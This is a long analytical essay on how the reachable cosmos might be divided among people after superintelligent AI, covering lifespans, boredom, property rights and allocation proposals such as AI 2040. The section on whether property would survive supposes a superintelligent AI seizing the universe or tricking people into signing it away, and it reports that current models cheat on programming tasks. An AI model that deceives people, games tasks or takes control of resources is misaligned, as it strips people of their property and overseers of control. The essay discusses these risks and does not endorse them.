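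A constitution could tell the majority to ignore offence at things it never sees. A British committee on obscenity took roughly this position, saying that coercing people because others were upset by the mere thought of their actions would deny them "any substantive liberty". Dworkin criticised this reasoning in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). The proposal he considered would only weigh such distress against other people's desires, and how much liberty remained would depend on what the majority found disgusting. He agreed that people need some right against majority disgust, but supporters of a ban deny that any such right exists, so it needs an argument.

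Dworkin also suspected that far more people would be upset by knowing that pornography was on display than would ever have to see it. The imbalance would be much greater with distant galaxies. Eight billion people could object to what happens in a galaxy that none of them will ever visit, and if a rule counted their distress at merely knowing about it, that distress could outweigh the wishes of a few million settlers.

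A supermajority rule would give minorities some protection. If a universal ban needed 95% support, a ban on sentient AI with 69% support would fail, while a ban on torture would probably pass. The same rule would let just over 5% of people block a ban that nearly everyone else considered essential.

### Paying people to change their plans

People could also trade over external preferences. Forethought suggests that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who cared more could pay for them to be treated better, if that was cheap enough.

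People with small shares could buy little of this. Suppose other owners hold nearly all of 10^18 stars, and treating digital minds better would reduce what their stars produce by 1%. Compensating them would take the equivalent of 10^16 stars, which is 100 times what all of humanity would own under policy C and more than a million times what it would own if each person had one star. If better treatment reduced output by only one part in a billion, people with one star each could compensate the other owners with about an eighth of their stars. They would do better to ask for this treatment as a condition of the original division, when others still needed their consent.

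Impartialists could instead offer objectors extra stars in return for accepting their plans. But, as with sacred sites, the stars might not compensate the objectors, and the offer would give other people a reason to pretend to be offended.

### Keeping regions ignorant of each other

The essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that stop information about the outer regions of the cosmos from reaching the inner ones, so people on Earth would never hear about galaxies full of blissful minds. Distance already provides some of this separation by delaying information.

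A firewall could work well if all that matters is how people feel. But Harsanyi argues that people want real outcomes, not just the belief that they have achieved them. Parents, for instance, want their children to actually be happy. A woman who wants nobody to be tortured gains nothing from a firewall that hides torture from her. It would also stop her from checking that others kept their promises, unless she trusted a monitor on the other side to check for her.

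Existing people would also know about the plan before it began. They would have to agree to a future they objected to and then forget about it, or keep it from their children. The essay accepts that people in the inner regions would lead worse lives than others without knowing it, and suggests moving them outwards when they die, if they would approve on reflection.

### A short list of universal prohibitions

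People could agree on a few rules that apply everywhere, instead of banning whatever a majority dislikes, and let each region decide the rest. A rule seems suitable if nearly everyone supports it, if it is only a small burden on the people it binds, and if a monitor can tell when someone has broken it.

A ban on torture comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses experiments by Caviola and colleagues to argue that most people's values support preventing the worst futures first. The center exists to promote that priority, and the participants were all American, but the experiments do show much stronger agreement about avoiding misery than about creating happiness. Total utilitarians would also have little reason to object to a ban.

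Even this rule would be hard to write. People disagree about which digital minds can suffer, so they might disagree about whether a given simulation is torture or a harmless video game. If the rule covered animals, it might require settlers to redesign every wilderness with animals in it. Following the rule would take more resources if it defined suffering broadly, but a narrow definition might miss most of the suffering in the cosmos.

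The list of prohibitions would also have to stay short. If each new one removed 5% of the remaining value for impartialists, twenty would leave only 36%. Every group would have a reason to ask for one more, particularly if it had already accepted somebody else's.

A group whose wish doesn't belong on the list could still ask for a local rule. A ban on simple blissful minds in the Milky Way alone would affect about one star in four million, using the low estimate of 10^18 stars. That would probably satisfy someone who dislikes living near such minds, but not someone who thinks creating them anywhere would be a tragedy.

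## Whether enhanced and very long-lived people would stay satisfied

The surveys and experiments described so far involved people who expect to live for about 80 years with an ordinary human mind. A division of the cosmos would also have to satisfy people who live for millions of years, or who enlarge their minds until they hardly resemble anyone alive today. No such people exist, so the only evidence comes from calculations and thought experiments.

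### Longer lives and growing consumption

A human body uses 100 watts, which is 2.6 × 10^-25 of the Sun's output. Someone who keeps using 100 watts needs the same fraction whether she lives for a century or the five billion years the Sun has left.

Growth is much harder to provide for. If her energy use starts at 100 watts and grows by 1% a year, she needs the whole Sun after t years, where

100 × 1.01^t = 3.8 × 10^26

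This gives a t of about 5,700 years. Owning the whole reachable universe would add only 4,600 years of growth, because on Ord's estimate she would need all of its power after 10,300 years. She would run short sooner than that, because nothing travels faster than light. After 8,000 years she would need the power of about 10 billion Suns, but even if stars were as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun, there would be only about 5 billion within 8,000 light years.

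No share could satisfy someone who wants 1% annual growth for ever, but a finite share could support slower growth for a very long time. If her energy use started at 100 watts and grew by about a millionth of a percent a year, it would take five billion years to reach the Sun's whole output. If it instead rose by 100 watts every year, it would be less than one part in 700 trillion of the Sun's output by then.

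### Adding up the years

Economists often treat the value of a life as a sum over its years:

U = u(c_1) + u(c_2) + … + u(c_T)

Here c_1 is her consumption in the first year, T is the number of years she lives, and u is the value of one year, which is zero once she is dead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if u is bounded, even exorbitant consumption produces only finite utility. But this bound applies to the value of each year, so the sum has no limit if the number of years has no limit.

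Suppose she owns a fixed stock of energy E, can store it without loss, and doesn't mind when her years come. If she uses c a year, she lives for E/c years, so

U = (E/c) × u(c)

She does best by choosing the c that maximizes u(c)/c. That choice doesn't depend on E, so doubling her energy doubles both the length of her life and her utility. Her preference for energy is linear even if she has no interest in luxury.

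*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a utility function that values a year of healthy life at 2 for someone on today's income, and the value rises with the natural logarithm of income. If energy use is proportional to income, this person should live on 37% of today's income to get the most value from her star. Each year would be worth half as much, but she would get 2.7 times as many, for a total about 36% higher.

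Some economic research supports the idea that rich people will want time more than luxuries. Bostrom cites the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argue that as societies get richer, extra consumption loses value quickly while extra years of life stay valuable, so a growing share of income goes to health.

The result changes completely if she discounts, meaning that she cares less about a year the further away it is. At a discount rate of ρ per year, the sum becomes

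U = u(c_1)/(1 + ρ) + u(c_2)/(1 + ρ)^2 + …

If every year is equally good and the discount rate ρ is 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, an endless life is worth only as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the first century provides 95% of that value. When ρ is small, getting 99% of an endless life's value takes about 4.6/ρ years. Even someone who discounted by one part in a billion per year would be almost fully satisfied after about 4.6 billion years, before the Sun burned out.

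### The lifespan objection

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, has an epilogue in which people own galaxies. Everyone is rich by today's standards, but wealth from before the transition largely determines who ends up with the most, because rich people can buy other people's claims.

A critic of this ending argues that the inequality would be in lifespans rather than luxuries. Luxuries have steeply diminishing returns, but someone who owned a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone who owned one, and could live about a thousand times as long. The critic compares the owner of a single galaxy to poor people in rich countries today, who rarely starve but still die because they can't get medicine or housing. The critic would bar people from selling the resources their lives depend on.

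The arithmetic is right for energy. If a person who uses 100 watts could store the Sun's remaining output, it would keep her alive for about 2 × 10^34 years, and the output of a galaxy or a thousand galaxies would last proportionally longer. But matter itself may not last that long, since experiments show only that protons survive for at least about 10^34 years.

She would also have to avoid accidents. Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years assumes that medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy young adult today. The Sun emits the energy she would use in an average lifetime at that risk in a tiny fraction of a trillionth of a second. More galaxies would not help her unless they made her safer. Bostrom mentions that people who uploaded their minds to computers could keep backup copies. If she had 17 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of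 destruction each year, and replaced any she lost, her annual chance of losing them all would be 10^-34. Storing 17 copies would take very little of a galaxy, but it would be much harder to make sure that no single war or software fault could destroy them all.

The objection depends both on whether she could survive that long and on whether the billionth year would add as much as the first. The table compares different holdings for someone who would otherwise have 40 years left, and assumes every star is like the Sun.

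| How she values extra years | One galaxy instead of one star | A thousand galaxies instead of one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year adds the same amount | 250 billion times as good | 1,000 times as good |
| Every doubling of her lifespan adds the same amount | 35% better | 7% better |
| She discounts at 3% a year | No noticeable difference | No noticeable difference |

If well-being consists only of how people feel, a happy billionth year is worth as much as a happy first one, and the top row is correct. Most people's choices probably wouldn't fit that row. Suppose someone who owns a star is offered a gamble with a 0.2% chance of living a thousand times as long and a 99.8% chance of dying today. If every year adds the same amount, she should accept, because the gamble doubles her expected lifespan. Almost anyone would surely refuse. They might refuse because they fear dying today rather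 than because distant years matter less to them, but either way they would prefer a secure star to a contest over galaxies.

People today don't say they want very long lives. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* describes surveys led by the psychologist Matthew Hornsey, in which people on average wanted to live to 90. Even when they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median answer was 120. The researchers surveyed people in nine countries and then in 27, according to their own account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Supplying everyone alive with 100 watts for 120 years would take about eight millionths of a second of the Sun's output.

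A healthy woman of 119 would probably not want to die the following year. She can want one more year each time she is asked, even if she did not want a million years at the start.

### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person who lived long enough would have no reason to go on. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir that stops her ageing. After 300 years she finds everything joyless, refuses another dose and dies.

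Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as the desire for food, assumes that one will stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, gives one a reason to stay alive. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. Given enough time, a person satisfies or loses interest in every categorical desire she has.
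2. She then either becomes intolerably bored or develops completely new categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she has no reason to go on living.
4. If all her desires are new, her earlier self had no reason to want that life.

So nobody now has a reason to want to live past that point. If Williams is right, the lifespan objection fails, because a finite and perhaps fairly short life would be enough for anyone.

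Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reject the first step. They grant that some pleasures are self-exhausting, since climbing Everest once may be enough, but argue that people can enjoy music, meals, sex and prayer indefinitely if they space them out. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved cold water after drinking it for 62 years. They also think people would always have projects that aren't about their own experiences, such as curing diseases or reading every good novel. In their view, Williams's supporters imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, when people keep writing new ones.

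Disease is a weak example because superintelligent AI might cure new diseases as fast as they appeared. The novels are a better example. There are about 10^2,863 ways to fill a page with 2,000 letters and spaces. Even if only one such page in 10^1,000 were worth reading, nobody could finish them in the 10^55 or so person-years that all accessible starlight could support.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2012 that even new things can stop feeling new. Someone who has seen billions of paintings may not find another one engaging. Pereira and Timmerman consider a strict version of this idea, in which satisfying a desire has no value after some number of repetitions. They object that nobody can say in a principled way how fast the value falls, and that it seems absurd to apply such a limit to close friendships.

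But a person could always enjoy another year and still gain very little from a vast number of them. If the second year were worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, five billion years would be worth about 23 first years. If each year's value fell with the square of its number, an endless life would be worth less than two. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give good reasons to think she would want to go on, but these don't show that her billionth year would add as much as her first. The pleasures they describe also take little energy, so someone happy with music, friends and cold water could live until the Sun burned out without needing the energy of a second star.

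Memory also affects whether people would stay satisfied. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw points out that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring only if the viewer remembers the other nineteen. Ordinary forgetfulness could therefore keep an immortal interested forever. Another philosopher, Roy Perrett, finds that prospect nauseating because the immortal would keep losing her progress and starting again. A person with an enhanced memory would have more to look back on, but might get bored sooner.

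Nobody can know in advance whether they would tire of life. Pereira and Timmerman describe arguments by A. G. Gorman and David Beglin that this makes it safer to stay mortal. Pereira and Timmerman reply that giving up an endless life is just as risky, since that life could have been infinitely good. The risk of boredom matters less for dividing resources, because someone with energy for a billion years could still choose to stop living after a thousand. The main loss would then be to whoever could have used the remaining energy.

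### Interest and purpose in "Deep Utopia"

Bostrom discusses similar questions in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a world where technology has solved every practical problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. AIs could always produce more, but the space of possible art might still run out. He is more pessimistic in passages quoted by steve.blog (2024), writing that if people have already had all the ideas, "successive life years bring less and less interestingness".

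He also suggests that people seek novelty partly because doing so led their ancestors to acquire useful knowledge and skills. If boredom is an evolved response, people might be able to adjust it. According to Astral Codex Ten, art in this utopia serves mainly to reassure people that they aren't cheating by producing good feelings directly, so they could change their standards for what is interesting a little whenever they ran out of interesting things.

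If interest runs out, very long-lived people could be satisfied with a limited number of years. If they can keep renewing it, they may go on wanting more time, but they would need new standards rather than more galaxies. Bostrom doesn't say which is more likely. A review excerpted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that he surveys possible answers instead of making specific predictions, and Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) says the discussion of interestingness mostly convinced its author that he was confused.

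### Larger minds and larger wants

Enhancement could give people desires they can't form today. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical being who appreciates art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. The frog doesn't miss the theatre, but it might want to go if it acquired a human mind.

People's present wishes for intelligence are also modest. In Hornsey's surveys, the median ideal IQ was about 130, well short of genius. But respondents answered with their current abilities, and someone who reached 130 might then want 160.

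If her brain's 20-watt power use doubled with every doubling of her mental capacity, a million watts would be enough for 15 doublings and the Sun's output for 84. Going further would require another star, and the nearest is more than four light years from the Sun, so a mind spread across the two would take years to complete any thought that needed both. Someone who wants to remain a single mind and think at a reasonable speed would therefore have little use for a galaxy. This limit doesn't apply to someone who wants as many separate copies of herself as possible.

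She might also get used to whatever she had. In the extreme case, she cares only about how much this year's consumption exceeds last year's, so a constant supply never pleases her for long. Neither a star nor a galaxy would then satisfy her, and the galaxy would allow only a few thousand more years of 1% annual growth than the star. As with rank, her dissatisfaction is a problem for premise 2 but not much of a reason to give her more. People don't seem to adapt this completely, since the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied over a decade later.

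Reflection could change people's wants more deeply than comfort does. Forethought compares moral reflection to a random walk. People who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres stay close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People today have done very little reflecting. In the future, each person could run billions of simulations of herself thinking for millions of years, with advice from differently trained AIs. Some people could stay human while others changed themselves into one of a million different forms. If, each century, 1% of the people who still had modest wants came to want as much as possible, and none changed back, half would have changed after about 6,900 years.

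Only some of these people would regret having settled for a star. Someone who became a total utilitarian would be glad that the other galaxies had gone to happy digital minds. The people with regrets would be those who became galaxy collectors or came to think that the galaxies should have served some other moral purpose.

### Editing desires

The same technology could make people easier to satisfy. Someone who finds she wants 1% growth forever could remove that desire and live happily on 100 watts.

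Her new contentment is as good as any other if only people's feelings matter. It is less clear that she has gained anything if what matters is whether people get what they want, because she has changed her desires to fit the world. If contentment produced this way always counted, premise 2 would be true but almost trivial, since a government could satisfy everyone without giving anyone a star, by providing 100 watts each and a treatment that made them grateful.

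One possible test is whether she would still choose to stop wanting galaxies if she could have them. A gambler who removes his craving would probably pass, since he would want to be rid of it even if he could afford to gamble. Someone who stops wanting galaxies only because other people have taken them all would fail, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. She may be better off than if she still wanted them, but her contentment is poor evidence that the division was generous, and even poorer if the people who took the galaxies chose the change for her.

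Many people might refuse such changes anyway. Pereira and Timmerman describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about 60 more happy years, but it would also change her tastes, friends and plans beyond recognition. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. If they are right, some people would rather keep an ambition that makes them unhappy than become someone without it.

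People could also edit themselves to want more. If larger wants earned a larger share, anyone could gain by making herself insatiable before the resources were divided. A fair rule would have to ignore wants that people had created for that purpose, but these might be hard to tell from wants that came from honest reflection.

### Present and future selves

If people's wants change this much, a division made at the transition can serve people as they are or as they will become, and the two can conflict sharply. A woman who discounts the future at 3% a year and sells everything she would need beyond the next 1,400 years gives up, by her present standards, about one part in 10^18 of the value of an endless life. After 1,399 of those years, she would see the same sale as the loss of nearly all the value of the life still ahead of her.

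One reason to give the later person a say is that people already do this for children. The philosopher David Benatar objects to Williams that a small child doesn't have the desires she will have as an adult, yet she has a reason to grow up. A parent who let a five-year-old trade her inheritance for sweets would wrong the adult she became. People who tell a survey that 120 years is enough may be like that child, without the desires they would have a million years from now.

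On the other hand, a later self may have values that the present person rejects. Derek Parfit imagined an idealistic young Russian nobleman who expects to become greedy with age. If he wanted to give his land away now, it would be odd to stop him for the sake of the man he is afraid of becoming. Similarly, someone might want most of the cosmos to go to others and regard a future wish to collect galaxies as a kind of corruption.

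The person-affecting view makes the later self's claim depend on identity. If the later self is a different person, as one reading of Williams suggests, then she is not one of the people now alive, and the view gives her no special claim to a share. If she is the same person, her later interests seem to count in full. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that projects can overlap like the threads of a rope, so that a person at 1,000 is still connected to herself at 30. But gradual change may not be enough to preserve identity, because people can lose it slowly as well as quickly, as Marya Schechtman argued in 2001. On an intermediate view, someone might care less about her later selves the less they resemble her. If her concern fell by 1% for every century between them, an endless life would be worth only about 10,000 years to her now.

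Nobody knows what they will come to want, so keeping a reserve would be a partial answer. Setting aside 1,000 stars for each person alive would take between one part in 120,000 and one part in 12 million of the accessible stars, which is less than policy C gives them. If someone came to want more years at a constant level of resource use, the reserve could let them live a thousand times as long as a single star would, but if they came to want 1% annual growth, it would keep them satisfied for only about 700 more years.

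## Proposals for carrying out the division

Even if there are enough accessible stars to set aside 1,000 for every living person, somebody would have to decide who owns which ones, whether owners may sell them, and who stops other people from taking them. Several writers took up these questions in 2026, after an argument about whether most people would own anything.

### Nearly everything for a few, or a moon for everyone

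Today, extra machines are of little use without workers to run them, which limits how much richer than everyone else the owners of capital can become. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published around the start of the year, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that this limit disappears if AI and robots can do all the work. Almost all income would then go to the people who own the robots, and those who invest best would end up with nearly everything. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone is equally wealthy and 1 if one person has all the wealth, would approach 1.

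One critic accepts the logic but says the essay relies on several unstated premises. Humanity must survive, and people must keep the capital rather than lose it to AIs. They must also manage it sensibly, even though AIs are far cleverer than they are. Governments must respect private property on any scale and redistribute little of it. The critic doubts that such a world could last.

Once world output had doubled about 16 times, a 1% tax could make everyone alive rich by giving each person $10 million a year, or $83 quadrillion in total. Patel thinks it would still be hard to justify a billionaire's heirs owning galaxies.

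Some of Trammell and Patel's remedies also look weak. An inheritance tax would raise little from people who never die. A rule that the rich must spend a minimum amount each year could make them waste matter and energy, which impartialists would strongly oppose.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries much less about inequality. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he argues that everyone will be fine even if a few oligarchs capture the future. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander's worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He advises people to seek a place in history by helping the transition go well rather than try to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

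The arithmetic supports him, since a tenth of just one galaxy is 25 billion stars, or three for each person alive. The outcome depends on whether anyone gives at all, as in Bostrom and colleagues' case for epsilon-magnanimity. Amodei may not be one of the oligarchs, or he may break a promise that no court can enforce. If ten oligarchs each had an independent 50% chance of giving something, the chance that nobody gave would be about 0.1%, compared with 50% for a single oligarch.

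| Premise | Capital owners get nearly everything | Everyone gets at least a moon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces all labour | Needed | Not needed |
| Humans stay in control of AI | Needed | Needed |
| Property rights survive | Needed | Needed |
| Governments redistribute little | Needed | Not needed |
| Some very rich owner is slightly generous | Not needed | Needed |

Both forecasts could come true together. If one person owned 10^18 stars and everyone else owned one each, the Gini coefficient would be above 0.9999999. A Gini coefficient near 1 is therefore poor evidence that people lack what they privately want, though it is a good reason to worry about rank and power.

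### The allocation in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) contains the most complete scheme. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which a "citizen's dividend" replaces people's wages. The dividend is tied to the world's computing power, so it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Around 2040, AIs that people have good reason to trust take control of nuclear weapons and similar means of force, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligent AIs then help delegates negotiate a treaty on space.

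An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe what the treaty might contain. (Alexander explains that the team kept this material out of the main text because galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.)

- Everyone receives a claim. Its average value is about one ten-billionth of the accessible resources.
- People can trade their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making them wait before they sell, but concedes that this is somewhat paternalistic.
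- The treaty could release resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.
- Under one plan in the epilogue, 10% of resources go to people who behaved altruistically.
- Universal rights forbid slavery and torture everywhere, and a superintelligent monitor on every probe could enforce property rights.

*AI 2040* gives existing people almost everything, a much larger share than Shulman and Bostrom suggested. Each person would get one ten-billionth of the accessible stars, which is between 100 million and 10 billion stars, compared with 12,000 to 1.2 million under policy C. Impartialists would get whatever the owners sell or give them. Premise 4, that everything left over can go to what impartialists value, therefore depends on the owners' choices.

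The part for altruists is the main exception, but it would be hard to award fairly. If altruists got 10%, 1% of people qualified, and everyone shared the other 90% equally, each altruist would get about 12 times as much as an ordinary person. People would have a strong reason to fake altruism, or to do only what the judges could measure. Some genuine altruists might also care about things that impartialists don't, such as preserving wilderness.

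Releasing resources in stages would give people time to learn what they want. However, if the stages came after 10 years, 100 years, 1,000 years and so on, the ninth would come after a billion years, when Ord's figures imply that a fifth of the accessible galaxies would be out of reach. Caretaker probes could avoid most of this loss by reaching the galaxies early and holding them until somebody decided how to use them.

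According to the supplement, AIs may have to do a lot of thinking to define torture and slavery for the universal rights, because it is unclear which experiences are bad and whether some are a necessary part of a very good life. One reader asked why, if AIs could settle that, the delegates wouldn't have them solve the rest of moral philosophy before signing anything. A co-author of the scenario replied that people should mostly hand such questions to the AIs, but that the team wanted to show in detail what the answers might look like. The co-author also accepted that making AIs good at philosophy may be very difficult.

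Other readers worry about owners who tell their AIs to keep them faithful to one creed forever. A ban on torture wouldn't prevent this. A right for residents to leave might help, as long as nobody had trained them never to want to leave. Defenders of the scheme reply that agreeing to tolerate each other's creeds has worked better than fighting over which one should rule, and that few creeds would stay the same for thousands of years.

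### What happens if people can sell

A critic compares the epilogue, in which rich people buy up other people's galaxies, to Russia in the 1990s. The government gave ordinary people shares in state companies, most people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies.

How far the comparison holds depends on the price of a galaxy. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were together worth as much as everything people own today, roughly $500 trillion, each would be worth $25,000. Billionaires own about $20 trillion, so they could buy 4% of the galaxies if they gave up everything they have on Earth. They could buy all of them only if each galaxy cost no more than $1,000, and at that price an average person would receive about $2,400 for her claim.

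Few people in *AI 2040* would need the money from selling a galaxy. The AI Futures Project expects average real wealth to rise about 200-fold during the 2030s, and someone who receives $1.6 million a year has little reason to sell a galaxy cheaply. But she may also have no use for it and no idea what it is worth. If most people were in that position, the price could fall very low unless buyers competed. A later government might then declare the sales unfair and cancel them.

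The critic's other complaint is that if money from before the transition buys galaxies afterwards, people have a reason to get rich quickly, even by taking reckless risks with AI. This is similar to the supplement's warning that if people expect to divide the cosmos according to bargaining power, they will spend the transition competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

### Unsaleable shares and later rounds

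The critic who argues that resources determine how long people can live would forbid people to sell their shares, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. American law already stops people from selling their organs or their right to Social Security benefits. The ban would prevent the Russian outcome, but it would block the trades that the compromise between moral views depends on. Someone who wanted only one star couldn't exchange her other 100 million for anything, and a total utilitarian couldn't buy them.

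A narrower ban would avoid this. If only the first 1,000 stars of each person's claim were unsaleable, at least 99.999% of the stars would still be available for trade. A reserve only protects people if it is useful, so it should include something close to home as well as stars in distant galaxies.

The critic also suggests dividing only the resources within 1,000 light years now, and assigning each further shell of 1,000 light years later, through a competition or a civic process. Shells of equal thickness would work poorly. There are fewer than ten million stars within 1,000 light years, so more than 830 people would have to share each star. Dividing everything would take 16.5 million rounds, about 2,500 of them before the shells reached the Andromeda galaxy. Releasing equal fractions of the total, as the supplement suggests, is much simpler.

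Later rounds let people correct mistakes, but they also give people time to prepare. Someone could make thousands of copies of herself to claim more shares. The critic would count copies as one person, but someone who raised thousands of loyal children would be harder to deal with. People could also use what they won in one round to enhance themselves and win the next.

Rules that expire, like the interim agreements of the satellite network Intelsat, would force a new decision each time they expire. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* notes that Intelsat's members began negotiating permanent rules after five years, which took effect four years later. Unlike Intelsat's members, however, one party to a cosmic division could become a billion times stronger than the others between rounds.

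### Income, quantity or percentage

A guarantee for existing people could take the form of an income, a fixed quantity of resources or a percentage of the total. The table compares them on four problems.

| Problem | Guaranteed income | Fixed quantity, such as one star | Percentage of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's wants grow | Works if the income grows too | Fails once wants exceed it | Works if wants grow no faster than the whole |
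| The population grows | The bill rises with each new person | New people need new stars | Each person's share shrinks |
| Somebody tries to take it | The payer can simply stop paying | The owner has to defend it | Others can hide part of the whole |
| The recipient later regrets a choice | She still gets next year's payment | She can't recover what she sold | She can't recover what she sold |

An income is the easiest to start, since governments already pay pensions, but somebody else always controls it. Once AI does all the work and strikes are useless, a government could halve the income of anyone whose politics it disliked. In *AI 2040*, AIs would stop a president from staging a coup, but they might not stop a majority from voting for such a cut.

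Tying the dividend to computing power protects its value if technology gives people new things to want. The payments in *AI 2040* rise 64-fold in two years. Without that link, an income of $25,000 would soon seem small in that economy. But a linked dividend would fall if governments agreed to run fewer computers.

A fixed quantity, such as one star, is easy to check because people can observe whether the star is there. But its value depends heavily on how the right is worded. A right to the star's light covers only the small part of its energy that fusion releases, while someone who owned its matter could one day feed it to a black hole and get hundreds of times as much. One star is also worth less to its owner as her neighbours get richer, if she cares about rank or needs to keep up with them to feel safe.

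A percentage solves that problem but is much harder to verify. Someone who owns 0.01% of everything has to know the total, and the other owners, millions of light years away, could underreport their holdings or delay their reports. A specific list of galaxies that made up the right percentage when the parties signed would be easier to enforce, but it would be a fixed quantity.

None of the three policies would work if the population grew without limit. If governments promised a star to everyone who would ever be born, and the population grew by 1% a year, the accessible stars would run out in 1,900 to 2,300 years. Under policy C, the human share would fall to one star per person after 940 to 1,400 years. Governments could limit the guarantee to people alive at the transition and let them leave their shares to their children, but large families would then have less per person.

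An income that can't be sold protects people from their own bad decisions, since they can waste only one year's payment at a time, and a reserve of matter protects them if the income stops. Neither replaces a trustworthy guardian, but someone with both has longer to respond if one fails.

### Whether property would survive

Every scheme so far assumes that AIs will respect the owners' rights. *on owning galaxies* argues that this shows a lack of imagination. Property rights are entries in government databases, and people with enough power have often ignored them, as the Spanish did when they took the Aztecs' gold. A superintelligent AI with its own goals could take the universe too, or trick people into legally signing it away. If there were many such AIs, they might respect each other's property but ignore human claims, much as people ignore the territory a dog has marked. An AI that cared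 about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

Defenders describe a third possibility, in which AIs behave like good remote workers. They serve their users, obey the law and accept instructions from a company board or government. Existing institutions, including money and property, could then continue. Critics reply that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, so companies haven't yet achieved even this kind of obedience.

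A legal allocation would work roughly as written only in this third case. If AIs took everything, no scheme would help. If AIs redistributed wealth for moral reasons, people might still get a generous share, but not because of their old title deeds.

One argument for property doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied a game in which two animals want the same prize, and each can fight or back down. If both fight, the winner gains V, say 10, and the loser is injured and loses C, say 30. A third strategy is for an animal to fight if it got there first and back down otherwise.

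- Two animals that both follow this rule average 5 each, since each is the owner half the time.
- An animal that always fights averages 0 against rule-followers. It takes 10 from those that back down but loses an average of 10 against owners.
- An animal that always backs down, but shares the prize if its opponent backs down too, averages 2.5.

The rule therefore survives whenever C is greater than V, which may be why wolf packs mostly stay out of each other's territory. But if C were only 2, an animal that always fought would average 7 and do better than the rule-followers. Humans could hardly injure a superintelligent AI, so the rule wouldn't protect them directly.

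Property rights among AIs might protect humans' shares indirectly. If an AI robbed humans, other AIs might stop trusting it and stop respecting its property too. Suppose an AI owns 1% of 10^18 stars and values each equally. Taking one star from every living person would gain it 8.3 billion stars, so it should refrain if the theft carried even a one in a million chance of losing everything it owned. Modest human claims are therefore safer than large ones. But the protection disappears if other AIs don't care what happens to humans, or if one AI is stronger than all the rest.

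Some legal scholars would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs would gain more from trade than from conflict. AIs would probably invest better than people and end up owning most of the capital. Someone who wanted only secure ownership of a star could accept that, but it would be a disaster for anyone who wanted humans to stay in charge.

### Waste of the remainder

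Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share would still leave most of the cosmos to be allocated. If 20 people owned 99% of it, they might use it in ways that benefit hardly anyone else. One commentator compares this outcome to an AI sparing the Solar System and turning the rest of the universe into paperclips. Neither outcome need be terrible for existing people with modest wants, but a total utilitarian would consider both almost as bad as extinction.

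A pledge like Amodei's wouldn't fix this. If every owner gave 10% of the galaxies to the less fortunate, two billion galaxies would go to people who might each want only one star. The recipients could give away the surplus, but the pledge wouldn't require them to create happy new beings with it.

Having more owners would reduce the risk that no galaxies are put to good use. If each of the 20 had an independent 10% chance of using her galaxies as impartialists would wish, the chance that none did would be about 12%, compared with 90% for a single owner. The expected share put to good use would be about 10% either way. Universal rights wouldn't raise it, because they ban the worst uses without requiring good ones.

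A tax could fund the share for everyone alive. Forethought suggests that the monitor on each probe might collect taxes for public goods, including resources set aside for impartial moral purposes. The monitor could tolerate a little tax evasion, since evasion would do far less harm than a universe-destroying experiment. Collecting the tax locally would also avoid shipping anything between galaxies. Someone who owned a galaxy but wanted only one star could give up 99% of it and still have everything they wanted. A person who wanted to collect galaxies would lose almost everything she wanted, so she would oppose the tax before the launch, when she could still block it.

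Future owners may be able to get most of a galaxy's energy from black holes long after its stars have burned out, so leaving a galaxy unused doesn't necessarily waste it. But the galaxy would be permanently lost if a monitor protected an idle owner's title for ever. To prevent this, the treaty could return a galaxy to common ownership if nobody had used it for a million years. The treaty would have to define use, since an owner might build one shrine and claim that she was using the whole galaxy, but the parties disagree about what galaxies are for.
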